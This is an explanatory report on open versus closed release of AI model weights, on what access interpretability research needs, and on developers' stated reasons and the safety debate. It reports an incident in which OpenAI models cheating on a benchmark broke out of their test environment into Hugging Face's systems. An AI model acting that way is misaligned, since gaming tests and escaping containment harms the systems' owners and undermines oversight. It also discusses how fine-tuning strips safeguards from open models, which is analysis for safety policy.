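# Why AI developers release models openly or keep them closed, and what this means for interpretability research

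## What open and closed release mean, and what access interpretability research needs

A large language model is a program that continues text one word or piece of a word at a time. Training produces a very large file of numbers called weights, and the developer, the company or institute that trains the model, decides who else may have that file. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot have released the weights of leading models for anyone to download, which makes these open-weight models. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private and sells access to the models, so Claude is a closed model. OpenAI and Google do both. OpenAI charges for its main GPT models but published the weights of two smaller ones, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. Google sells access to Gemini and offers its Gemma models for download.

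Developers give commercial, scientific and safety reasons both for releasing models openly and for keeping them closed. Their choice determines which models outsiders can examine. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, and those who work on mechanistic interpretability try to explain its behaviour by the computations it performs. Most of that work requires access to more than the model's answers.

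### A prompt passing through a model

When a model receives the prompt "The capital of France is", it splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer multiplies the lists by its weights, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and outputs new lists. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with the prompt, while the weights stay the same.

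After the last layer, the model turns its final list of activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the list holds two activations, 2 and 1, and the vocabulary holds two tokens, "Paris" and "Lyon". The weights for "Paris" are 3 and 1, and those for "Lyon" are 2 and 1. The model multiplies each activation by the matching weight and adds the results, so "Paris" scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 and "Lyon" scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. To get probabilities, the model raises *e* to each score and divides each result by their total, which gives "Paris" 88 per cent and "Lyon" 12 per cent.

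A gradient measures how fast a result changes when one number changes slightly. If the first "Paris" weight rises from 3 to 3.1, the "Paris" score rises from 7 to 7.2, so the gradient of that score with respect to that weight is 2. Training consists largely of computing such gradients for all the weights at once and adjusting each weight slightly to make the correct next token more likely. Researchers also compute gradients with respect to activations to see which activations an answer depends on.

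Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and the toy model has four, but the same logic applies to both. Anyone who has the weights can compute the activations and gradients for any prompt, while a customer who only receives the word "Paris" from a server can't compute either.

### From secret models to fully open ones

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorted the systems of 2018 to 2022 into six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and later papers on openness still use the scheme. At the first level, only the developer can use the model, as with DeepMind's Gopher. The second is staged release. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes, smallest first, over nine months, while it and outside partners studied possible harms. The third is hosted access through a website or app, such as ChatGPT. The fourth is access through an application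 programming interface, or API, which OpenAI used to release GPT-3. An API lets a customer's own software send prompts and sometimes lets the customer train the model further, but the weights stay on the server. The fifth level is downloadable weights, and the sixth is full openness, with the training data and code published too. Solaiman's examples of full openness were GPT-J, from the collective EleutherAI, and BLOOM, from a research community of more than a thousand people.

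A developer can also gate access to a model, restricting it to people the developer has approved. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the company offered it to trusted defenders of critical software. Gating works tolerably on a server, where the developer can close an account, but badly for downloads, because people can pass the file on. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on a server for a while before publishing the weights, but according to Solaiman the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

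Some steps between the six levels add much more for interpretability research than others. Moving from a website to an API gives a researcher convenience and perhaps some output probabilities, while moving from an API to a downloaded model gives access to every number in the Paris example.

People often call downloadable models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, objects to this. Its Open Source AI Definition requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system. To make this possible, it requires developers to release the parameters (the weights and similar settings), the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. An open-weight release only has to include the parameters. Its licence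 may also restrict use, as Google's licence for Gemma 4 does according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its data that the definition requires. Some models would meet the definition, but they come mostly from research groups. The definition may also be looser than researchers want, because it accepts a full description of data that the developer cannot share. A fully open model, in the sense that matters for interpretability, includes the data itself.

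A university group can have the legal right to download and study a model but lack the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips in a compressed form, and twelve at its original precision with the longest inputs. The chips cost $200,000 to $300,000, not including servers and electricity.

### What the investigator can see

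Auditors describe access by what an investigator can see and do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as output probabilities or selected activations. White-box access includes all internals, including gradients, and lets the investigator fine-tune the model (train it further). The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

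Terms for levels of access don't have fixed meanings. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a guide to investigating AI incidents, uses "grey-box" for access to server logs, prompts and records of what an AI agent did, but not to the model's internals. A company that deploys someone else's model has this kind of access, but can't use it for interpretability research because logs contain no activations.

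Training data does not fit the scale well either. The forensics guide counts it as part of white-box access, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically excludes it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) puts data, code and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. This separation is helpful because only some interpretability methods need the data.

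### Four methods and their needs

Probing tests whether a model's activations carry a given piece of information. A researcher collects statements labelled true or false, runs each through the model and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains a probe, a small model that predicts the label from the activations. The simplest kind computes *p* = σ(*w·a* + *b*), where *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are the numbers the probe learns, and σ converts the result to a probability. If the probe does well on statements it has not seen, the activations carry the information, though the model may not use it. Probes need little compute and data. The lie detectors in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) had between 1,200 and 30,000 parameters and learned from 100 to 3,000 queries per model. The same study measured access by the number of layers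 the auditor could read, and money alone does not provide that access.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. The researcher runs "The capital of France is" and saves the activations, then runs "The capital of Italy is" and overwrites the activations at one layer and token with the saved ones. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the saved activations carried the information about the country that the model uses to answer. Repeating the swap at every layer and token produces a map of where the answer comes from. The map depends on the pair of prompts, so careful researchers try several pairs. The method requires writing to activations as well as reading them, so a service that only returned activations would not support it.

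Sparse autoencoders address a different difficulty, which is that a single activation seldom has a single meaning and may rise for several unrelated topics. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a list of activations *a* as a much longer list of features *f*, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds an approximation *â* of the original. Training minimises ‖*a* − *â*‖² + λΣ|*fᵢ*|. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then read the passages on which a feature is active, guess what it stands for, and check the guess by turning the feature up or down and watching the model's output. Training a sparse autoencoder can take activations from billions of tokens, all from the same layer of the same model. The result generally doesn't fit other models, so a researcher who moves to a new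 model has to repeat much of the work.

The last method traces a behaviour back to the training data. Retraining a large model without a document to see whether the behaviour disappears costs far too much, so influence methods approximate the result with gradients. The researcher computes how the weights would have to move to make the behaviour more likely and how training on a given document moves them. If the two directions agree, the document probably contributed. Researchers can also intervene during training. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes a study in which researchers added new information to the training data of Olmo, a fully open model from the research institute Ai2, and watched the model memorise or forget it. The study relied on the full dataset and on checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

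| Method | What the researcher has to do | Least access in principle | What usually supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Read activations for labelled inputs | Grey-box: activations from at least one layer | Open weights |
| Activation patching | Read activations and overwrite them during a run | Grey-box, with permission to write | Open weights |
| Sparse autoencoders | Read activations for a very large body of text; overwrite them to test features | Grey-box in bulk, with permission to write | Open weights |
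| Tracing to training data | Compute gradients and compare them across training documents | White-box plus the training data, and checkpoints for studies of learning | A fully open model |

Black-box access supports none of the four, but three of them do not, in principle, require the researcher to have the weights. A developer could run the experiments on its own servers and return the results, an arrangement known as structured access. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded service in the United States, already lets researchers read and alter the activations of large open-weight models that they could not run themselves. Charnock and colleagues think that developers of closed models could offer something similar with suitable safeguards, but warn that even output probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design.

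### What a closed model can and cannot establish

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) ask which scientific conclusions a researcher can draw from a model, given how much its developer discloses. They identify three obstacles to drawing such conclusions from closed models.

One problem with closed models is versioning. A finding about a model is of little use if the model's name refers to a different version a month later. Developers of closed models update them, sometimes without notice, and retire them when newer ones sell better. On a test of whether numbers are prime, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions. Neither version of GPT-3.5 is still available, so nobody can repeat the experiment. A provider could fix most of this by letting users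 pick an exact version and promising to keep it available, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of none that promised this. Researchers can avoid the problem with an open-weight model by keeping a copy.

The credit assignment problem is that researchers testing a chat product may not know which part of it produced an answer. The product may include a hidden system prompt, filters, web search, a calculator, or more than one model. When it gets a sum right, the language model may have contributed little. Developers usually don't disclose even the rule for choosing each word from the model's probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable way for users to solve this problem. Researchers can still study the product as a whole, provided they draw no conclusions about why it behaves as it does.

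Another problem is information restriction. A closed model returns text, but text alone can't answer many research questions. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. To learn whether a model understands the physical world, a researcher would compare the probability it gives to "leaves", which is odd but possible, with the probability it gives to "water". The model's top answer doesn't reveal either probability. Asking the model to state them doesn't help, because the figures it writes may not match the ones it computes. Some APIs return probabilities for the words the model produced. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model that returns internal states.

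They conclude from these obstacles that a closed model is enough to prove that some system can do a task, or to generate a solution that people can check, such as a mathematical proof. It is enough "only in principle" for evaluating a model, comparing models or explaining behaviour from outputs, if someone first solves the relevant problems. It is not enough for mechanistic interpretability. Open weights are only sometimes enough for mechanistic work, since finding where a behaviour came from may also require training data, training code, checkpoints or several training runs.

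The flat "no" describes how companies sell models today. It applies only to outsiders, because a company's own staff have the weights. Most of the reason for it would disappear if a company let outsiders read and overwrite the activations of a fixed version of its model, which it could do without releasing the weights.

Michaelov and colleagues argue that reported performance alone is generally not a good reason to prefer a closed model, even if science ought to study the most capable models. They reason that calling closed models the most capable requires comparing them with other models, and closed models do not provide what a reliable comparison needs.

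This is a fair warning about developers' own scores, but several organisations with different tests find the closed models ahead, and hidden prompts and version changes seem unlikely to produce that pattern every time. The reply also doesn't help someone who needs to understand a particular closed model because many people depend on it. That person has to hope that what holds inside an open-weight model also holds inside the closed one, which experiments would have to test.

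### How far behind the open-weight models are

The newest estimate of the gap dates from 3 December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) checked when a publicly available closed model had first matched the scores of the best open-weight models on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

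The lag depends a lot on the day it is measured. It was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it has grown by a day each day since and will keep growing until another open-weight model scores higher. An average varies less. Epoch AI computed the lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 on its own index, which combines many benchmarks, and got a mean of four months, compared with three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

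Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. If it had required the open-weight model to score higher, the average lag would have been six months.

In some fields the gap is wider. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) gives that figure for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the preceding version, GLM-5.2, and placed it four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from the six to ten months it had measured for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

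The estimates suggest that an outside researcher with enough hardware can examine the internals of a model about as capable as the best closed models were three to six months earlier. The actual lag is probably somewhat longer. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on the public tests that dominate such indices, and that the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models.

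## What developers say about their release choices, and what they have done

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months because the companies with the most capable models keep them on their own servers. The reasons companies give for publishing or withholding weights are easiest to compare in statements from July 2026, when much of the industry signed a letter in favour of open weights and Anthropic answered it three days later.

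### The letter of July 2026 and Anthropic's reply

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July, and within a week Trump administration officials were discussing whether to ban American companies from using Chinese models. On 24 July dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir, responded with an open letter.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives mainly economic reasons for releasing weights. The signatories argue that startups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They also say that competition extends from developers to cloud services, chips and applications, and that customers keep control of their data and avoid being locked in to one supplier. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard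 to trace. They oppose prohibition because they think defenders need models as good as the attackers' and outsiders who can examine a model will find its flaws.

Google and OpenAI were not on the list at first but joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. The list had grown to 235 companies by the end of the week, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an essay from RedMonk, a firm of software industry analysts. The final list includes Goodfire, an interpretability company, and EleutherAI. Anthropic isn't on it, and neither is Ai2, which published its own statement on the same day.

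Signing the letter didn't require a company to release anything. The signatories ask policymakers for computing power for startups and researchers, shared datasets and tools, and restraint in regulating open models. They also describe a market in which customers use frontier models for the hardest problems and cheaper, specialised models for everything else. OpenAI and Google already sell closed frontier models and give away smaller ones, so they could sign without changing what they do.

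Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied in a statement published on 27 July that the company had never advocated one, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, whether or not it publishes the weights. He thinks the most dangerous model might be one that only an army or a security ministry ever sees.

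Open weights matter more to his other fear, that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones in this respect because guardrails are hard to apply to them, nobody can easily monitor their use, and the developer can't withdraw them. But he argues that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He asks instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

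Anthropic's handling of its newest models fits these reasons. It restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, which presumably cost it sales. The reasons explain less well why it keeps older models closed. Open-weight models already outperform the Claude models of a year or two ago, so publishing those Claude weights would give attackers little that they can't already download, and Amodei himself says a harmless open-weight model is a public good. Commercial reasons would explain why Anthropic keeps them closed. Published weights would show competitors how the company designs its models, and some customers would run the old models themselves, paying only for the hardware.

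### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI cited safety when it held back GPT-2 in 2019. According to RedMonk, it feared a flood of spam and offensive text. It kept GPT-3 closed in 2020 and did not publish the weights of another large language model until gpt-oss.

Worry about misuse could explain why OpenAI delayed GPT-2, since it did finish that release. It explains less well why OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed, because misuse gave it little reason to do so once people could download better models from other developers. RedMonk thinks that vendors saw the prospect of enormous growth and closed their models at least partly to create a scarcity they could charge for. Still, a developer can have both motives, and in 2020 OpenAI could not have known how soon others would catch up.

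OpenAI's present position is unclear. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, a spokesperson describes open source as part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework for evaluating models and managing risks. OpenAI has not explained how the framework would treat open weights. The spokesperson added that China's progress with open-weight models was not an argument against openness. The article also reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic warn policymakers about powerful open models. It cites critics, including the presidential adviser David Sacks, who say that safety rules could end up protecting the largest companies from competition.

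Google sells its more capable models, Gemini, and openly releases Gemma, a family of smaller models trained on Gemini's outputs. By signing the letter, Google endorsed the general case for open weights, but that case doesn't explain why Google opens only Gemma. RedMonk suggests that the explanation lies in Google's other businesses, since advertising can pay for the models and the models bring customers to Google's cloud service. Customers who need the strongest model still have to pay for Gemini, which is closed, so researchers who want to look inside a Google model have to study Gemma.

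### Meta's reversals

Meta has moved from releasing its models openly to keeping them closed, and then partly back, giving reasons along the way. Its record is therefore the best available test of whether a developer's stated reasons explain its release choices.

Meta launched the Llama models in February 2023 and became the best-known American advocate of open weights. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, explained why in an essay that Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes at length. He argued that a developer gives up little advantage by opening a model, because competition is so intense that rivals will soon have something similar. He also argued that open models would be safer because, if everyone has models of the same generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to hold bad actors in check. Hamza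 Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, objected in Time that some large actors are themselves dangerous, since authoritarian states could use Llama to entrench their power.

A year later Zuckerberg was more guarded. In a public letter of July 2025, *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On an earnings call that day he denied that his thinking had changed much. His reasons for caution were that some models had grown so large that few outsiders could use them, that sharing them might mainly help competitors, and that AI would raise new safety concerns as it approached superintelligence.

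Zuckerberg's remark about competitors is nearly the opposite of what he wrote in 2024. His point about size also looks weaker now, because Meta later published a model twice as large as the largest Llama 3.1, and cloud companies offered it to customers from the day of its release. Safety could justify caution about future models, though he didn't name a capability that would make a model too dangerous to release.

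Meta's circumstances had changed more than the technology. Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed users, and Meta later admitted that it had tuned unreleased versions of the model to raise its benchmark scores. Meta never published the weights of Behemoth, a large model it had announced. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

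The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, as a closed model on 8 April 2026. People could use it in Meta's products, and selected partners could try it through an API. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that this made it harder to access than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said only that it hoped to open later versions.

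The safety findings in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) offer some support for keeping the model closed. Meta credited the model's refusals on biological and chemical weapons partly to guardrails in the surrounding system, which people who downloaded the model would not get, and it judged the model safe "given its deployment context". In its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta acknowledged that determined users could still get around the safeguards. But it also reported that Muse Spark lacked the autonomous capability needed for Meta's worst cyber and loss-of-control scenarios. Meta did not say that safety was the main obstacle to an open release when it broke with three years of open releases, which suggests that it was not.

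In July Meta began selling a closed successor, Muse Spark 1.1, at low prices. Zuckerberg accused other developers of charging very high margins. *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes that Meta, like Google, can subsidise its models with advertising revenue, which companies that depend on API fees and subscriptions cannot do.

Zuckerberg argued for openness again on 10 August in an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He favours open models because they help to spread AI capabilities, which he thinks would keep power balanced. He argues that one person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. Likewise, one person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had those skills, people would fix the flaws in their software. He also opposes restrictions on foreign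 open models. He promised that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", now that its new unit was running, and that independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases.

On the same day, Meta announced Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that it had distilled from Muse Spark. Muse Glimmer runs on a personal computer and is licensed under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with few conditions. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark 1.2, would follow in the coming weeks.

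The balance-of-power argument cannot explain the timing, because it applied just as well in April, when Meta kept Muse Spark closed. The remark that the unit was up and running explains it better, since a team rebuilding its whole training process might reasonably postpone the work of a public release. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, suggests that Meta also saw openness as a way to stand out from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had outperformed its recent ones, and to win political support. PPC Land, a trade publication for advertisers, noted that Zuckerberg never mentions advertising, which had earned Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter.

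In October, Meta released a closed model and an open one within a week. It kept Muse Wonder, its strongest model, closed, and a few days later, on 15 October, it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) placed Muse Spark Open well ahead of any earlier American open model but behind the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. He thinks it was probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, published when Meta already had a version 1.3.

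Wang said that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Meta's actions support the security reason to some extent. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta explains that it gave the model additional safety training because open weights carry risks of their own, and the model card advises users to add guardrails. "Performance" is vaguer, but it probably means that Meta doesn't want to give its best results to competitors.

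The licence helps to separate the two reasons. Lambert lists its main conditions:

- A product that uses the model must display the words "Built with Muse".
- A company that earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta to deploy the model.
- Users must accept a policy on permitted uses.
- The conditions extend to modified versions of the model and to its outputs.

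A policy on permitted uses could improve safety, though someone planning an attack would ignore it. The revenue threshold lets Meta charge large companies, and the required label advertises Meta through small ones, but neither improves safety. The rule about outputs is awkward because Zuckerberg had defended distillation in August on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Lambert finds it legally unclear whether developers may safely use Muse Spark Open's outputs to train other models. The licence permits internal research.

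European law may be another motive. Kitson notes that the EU's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties if they pose no systemic risk. This exemption fits Muse Glimmer, which is small and has a standard licence, much better than Muse Spark Open.

Kitson also sees a conflict between the closed Muse Wonder and Zuckerberg's warning about developers who keep their most powerful models secret. But the warning, at least in the August essay, is about developers who train powerful models and keep them for themselves, and Meta offers Muse Wonder to the public. Zuckerberg can therefore follow his principle and still withhold the weights, but a principle that allows this does little to help interpretability researchers.

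Safety concerns and commercial interests would both give Meta reason to keep its strongest model closed and open a weaker one. Only commercial interests explain the revenue clause and Meta's retreat in 2025 from its claim that openness gives little away. They also fit the change since the Llama years. In 2024 Meta gave away its best model, and rivals earned the money from selling access. By the summer of 2026 Meta was selling access itself, and publishing its best model's weights would have undercut those sales.

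### Developers in China, Mistral and Ai2

The fullest account from a Chinese developer comes from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which makes the GLM models, in a risk framework it wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety and governance organisation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of benefit from open weights: outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption, and a spread of power beyond a few countries and companies. It mentions interpretability under research.

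A developer can open a closed model at any time, but an open release cannot be undone. Users can remove the model's safeguards and share the modified version. Tse and colleagues conclude that a capability that would be tolerable in a model kept on a company's server may be intolerable in one that people can download, and that developers should suspend a release that crosses certain red lines.

Z.ai's conduct with GLM-5.3 broadly matched this. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. But parts of the framework suit the company. It recommends lighter checks on models well below the closed frontier, which favours a developer some months behind on cyber tasks. It also leaves out loss-of-control risks, on the ground that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes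 them worse.

For the other Chinese developers, licences and finances are the better guide to their release choices. Moonshot gave Kimi K3 a more restrictive licence than K2. Lambert explains that open-weight developers use revenue thresholds like Meta's to get a share of the income when other companies sell access to their models. Alibaba, which also runs a cloud business, released a 27-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.8-Max under the Apache licence and the 2.4-trillion-weight version under terms that restrict commercial use. At Christmas 2024, DeepSeek published the weights of the model that made it famous, and a month later Nvidia briefly lost more than half a trillion dollars in market value.

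RedMonk sees open weights as "a tactic, not a business model". It doubts that startups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot can pay for them indefinitely, and says state support, including a national fund of about $8 billion, is one reason they have managed so far. If RedMonk is right, the tightening of licences may be an early sign of financial strain. Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers have often taken a hundred days or more. RedMonk thinks commercial motives now explain such delays more often than safety reviews do.

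Mistral, the leading French developer, signed the July letter, endorsing its arguments about competition and customers' control. It announced Mistral Large 4 in mid-October 2026 as a challenge to the Chinese lead in open weights, but Lambert noted on 17 October that the company had not yet released the weights.

Ai2 goes furthest, making its Olmo models fully open for scientific reasons. Its *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that researchers should be able to check the evidence behind a model instead of relying on a developer's assurances, and gives examples of work that needed more than weights. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can make models' improvement look greater than it is. A group at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins compared the knowledge cutoff date a model gives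 with the information it actually relies on.

Ai2 acts more consistently with its statements than any company discussed here. The institute says it doesn't exist to make a profit, so it gives up no sales by publishing everything. Its reasons for openness are also the only ones that require releasing training data, because customers who want low prices and control over their own systems can get both from weights alone.

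### The safety argument, premise by premise

The argument that some models are too dangerous to publish depends on five claims:

1. A developer cannot take weights back.
2. Safeguards do not stay on a model that anyone can modify.
3. Without safeguards, the model lets people do harm they could not otherwise do.
4. Defenders do not gain enough from the same model to make up for this.
5. Keeping the weights private prevents more harm than it causes.

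Nobody in the debate seriously disputes that release is irreversible. The signatories of the July letter and Z.ai both admit it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that a developer can ask websites to stop distributing a file but can't recall existing copies. They add that limits on who may download a model are hard to enforce, as Meta found with the first Llama in March 2023.

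The evidence on safeguards mostly supports Amodei. According to Tse and colleagues, a few harmful examples are enough to undo a model's safety training, and an attacker can prompt the model itself to write them. Methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge tend only to hide it, and researchers have recovered it by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they adapt it to their own work.

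Closed models also have weaknesses. The letter's signatories point out that attackers can breach or misuse these models, which can also fail in ways outsiders can't see. Kapoor and colleagues observed in 2024 that customers could also train away the safeguards of closed models when the developer offered fine-tuning. But the developer of a closed model can close an account or repair a fault for everyone at once.

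Removing dangerous material before training is a more durable defence for open models, because nobody can reactivate something the model never learned. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist tampering far better than models patched afterwards, with no loss on unrelated tasks. However, a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or let the model search for it. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in modules as another promising approach. If either method works well enough, safeguards would survive release and the argument's second claim would no longer hold.

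Kapoor and colleagues defined the marginal risk of an open model as how much it adds to the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. If a search engine already gives a would-be attacker the same instructions, the model adds little risk, even if its answers look alarming. Their review of seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, bioweapons, disinformation and scams, found that most studies had not made this comparison.

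That finding concerned the models of early 2024, which were far weaker than today's, and Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models and defences improved. The test is still useful, but according to Tse and colleagues most evaluations still fail to apply it systematically. It is also hard to apply because the result depends on the baseline. A closed model that refuses a request is a very different baseline from one whose refusals a user can easily evade. The baseline also changes as each open release becomes part of the existing technology against which people judge the next one, so a series of releases could add a lot of risk in total even if each added very little.

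The sharpest disagreement is over attack and defence. The letter's signatories say that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and a recent incident gave them an example. During a test, OpenAI models trying to cheat on a benchmark broke out of their closed environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models. Hugging Face asked commercial closed models to analyse the attack logs, but the models refused on security grounds, so the company used GLM, which it could run itself.

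The incident supports the letter's points that closed models can do damage and that a defender may need a model nobody else can switch off. It doesn't prove that defenders gain more than attackers overall. A developer could also have solved Hugging Face's problem by giving known defenders a version with fewer refusals, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But a company under attack may not have time to apply for access.

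Amodei thinks it at least as likely that attackers gain more, and his main example is biology. A capable model might quickly help someone turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case. Zuckerberg replies in the August essay that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, and that governments can control physical materials more easily than knowledge. That history is less reassuring if lack of skill was one of the things holding people back, because a model that supplies the skill removes that barrier. In software, unlike biology, a defender can fix a flaw quickly and send the fix to everyone, so it is quite possible that the letter is right about cybersecurity and Amodei is right about viruses.

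Even if Amodei is right about all this, keeping weights private has drawbacks. The letter's signatories warn that a few closed models would become single points of failure and leave critical technology with a handful of companies. They also say open weights help researchers develop safeguards. Amodei doubts that they necessarily do. Interpretability research gives the signatories' claim some support because it depends mostly on open weights, but understanding open models better doesn't guarantee safer models.

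Amodei says that any extra risk from open weights should emerge from testing and not be "decided in advance", so he doesn't conclude from the argument that developers should keep all capable models closed. The results would depend heavily on what the tests measure. If testers examine each model as the developer supplies it, safeguards count in favour of both open and closed models. Tse and colleagues would have open-weight developers measure what a skilled, well-funded attacker could get the model to do after further training, while a closed model can be judged with its monitoring and refusals in place. Two equally capable models could then get different results, and a mandatory test would in practice forbid the release of some weights. The July dispute over whether Anthropic wants a ban arises partly because the company opposes banning open-weight models as a category but supports a procedure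 that could stop particular ones.

### How far to trust the statements

Axios wrote in July that a company's source of income helps to predict its position on open weights. Nvidia sells chips, which every additional model needs to run. IBM can sell consulting and software around its open Granite models. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that nobody else has, and cheap alternatives would reduce their margins. A company's position can also change as its business changes. In 2025 Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud division, said of developing such models, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Amazon signed the letter in July 2026, and by December it had published the best American open-weight model.

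A company's argument can be correct even when the company benefits from making it. Releasing weights is irreversible whether or not Anthropic profits from saying so, and open models do give customers control, even though they also bring Nvidia sales. But which true points a company emphasises is weak evidence about its motives, because it would probably emphasise the same ones if it cared only about money.

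Statements are stronger evidence when they go against the speaker's interest. Z.ai depends on open releases but describes how easily people strip the safeguards from open models. The letter's signatories accept that open weights carry distinct risks. Amodei says that a ban on Chinese models would shield American companies from competition and do nothing about misuse. Actions against a developer's interest are stronger evidence too, such as when Z.ai delays a release for testing or Anthropic limits the sale of a new model.

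Developers' statements are least reliable as predictions of what they will release. A researcher who read Zuckerberg's essay in July 2024 would have expected Meta's next generation of models to be open, and might have planned several years of work around them. Meta now promises to open "some" models, and it will choose which. Published weights are a firmer basis for planning because nobody can withdraw them. A researcher who has a copy of Llama can keep studying it whatever Meta decides about Muse.

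## Economic models of when opening a model pays

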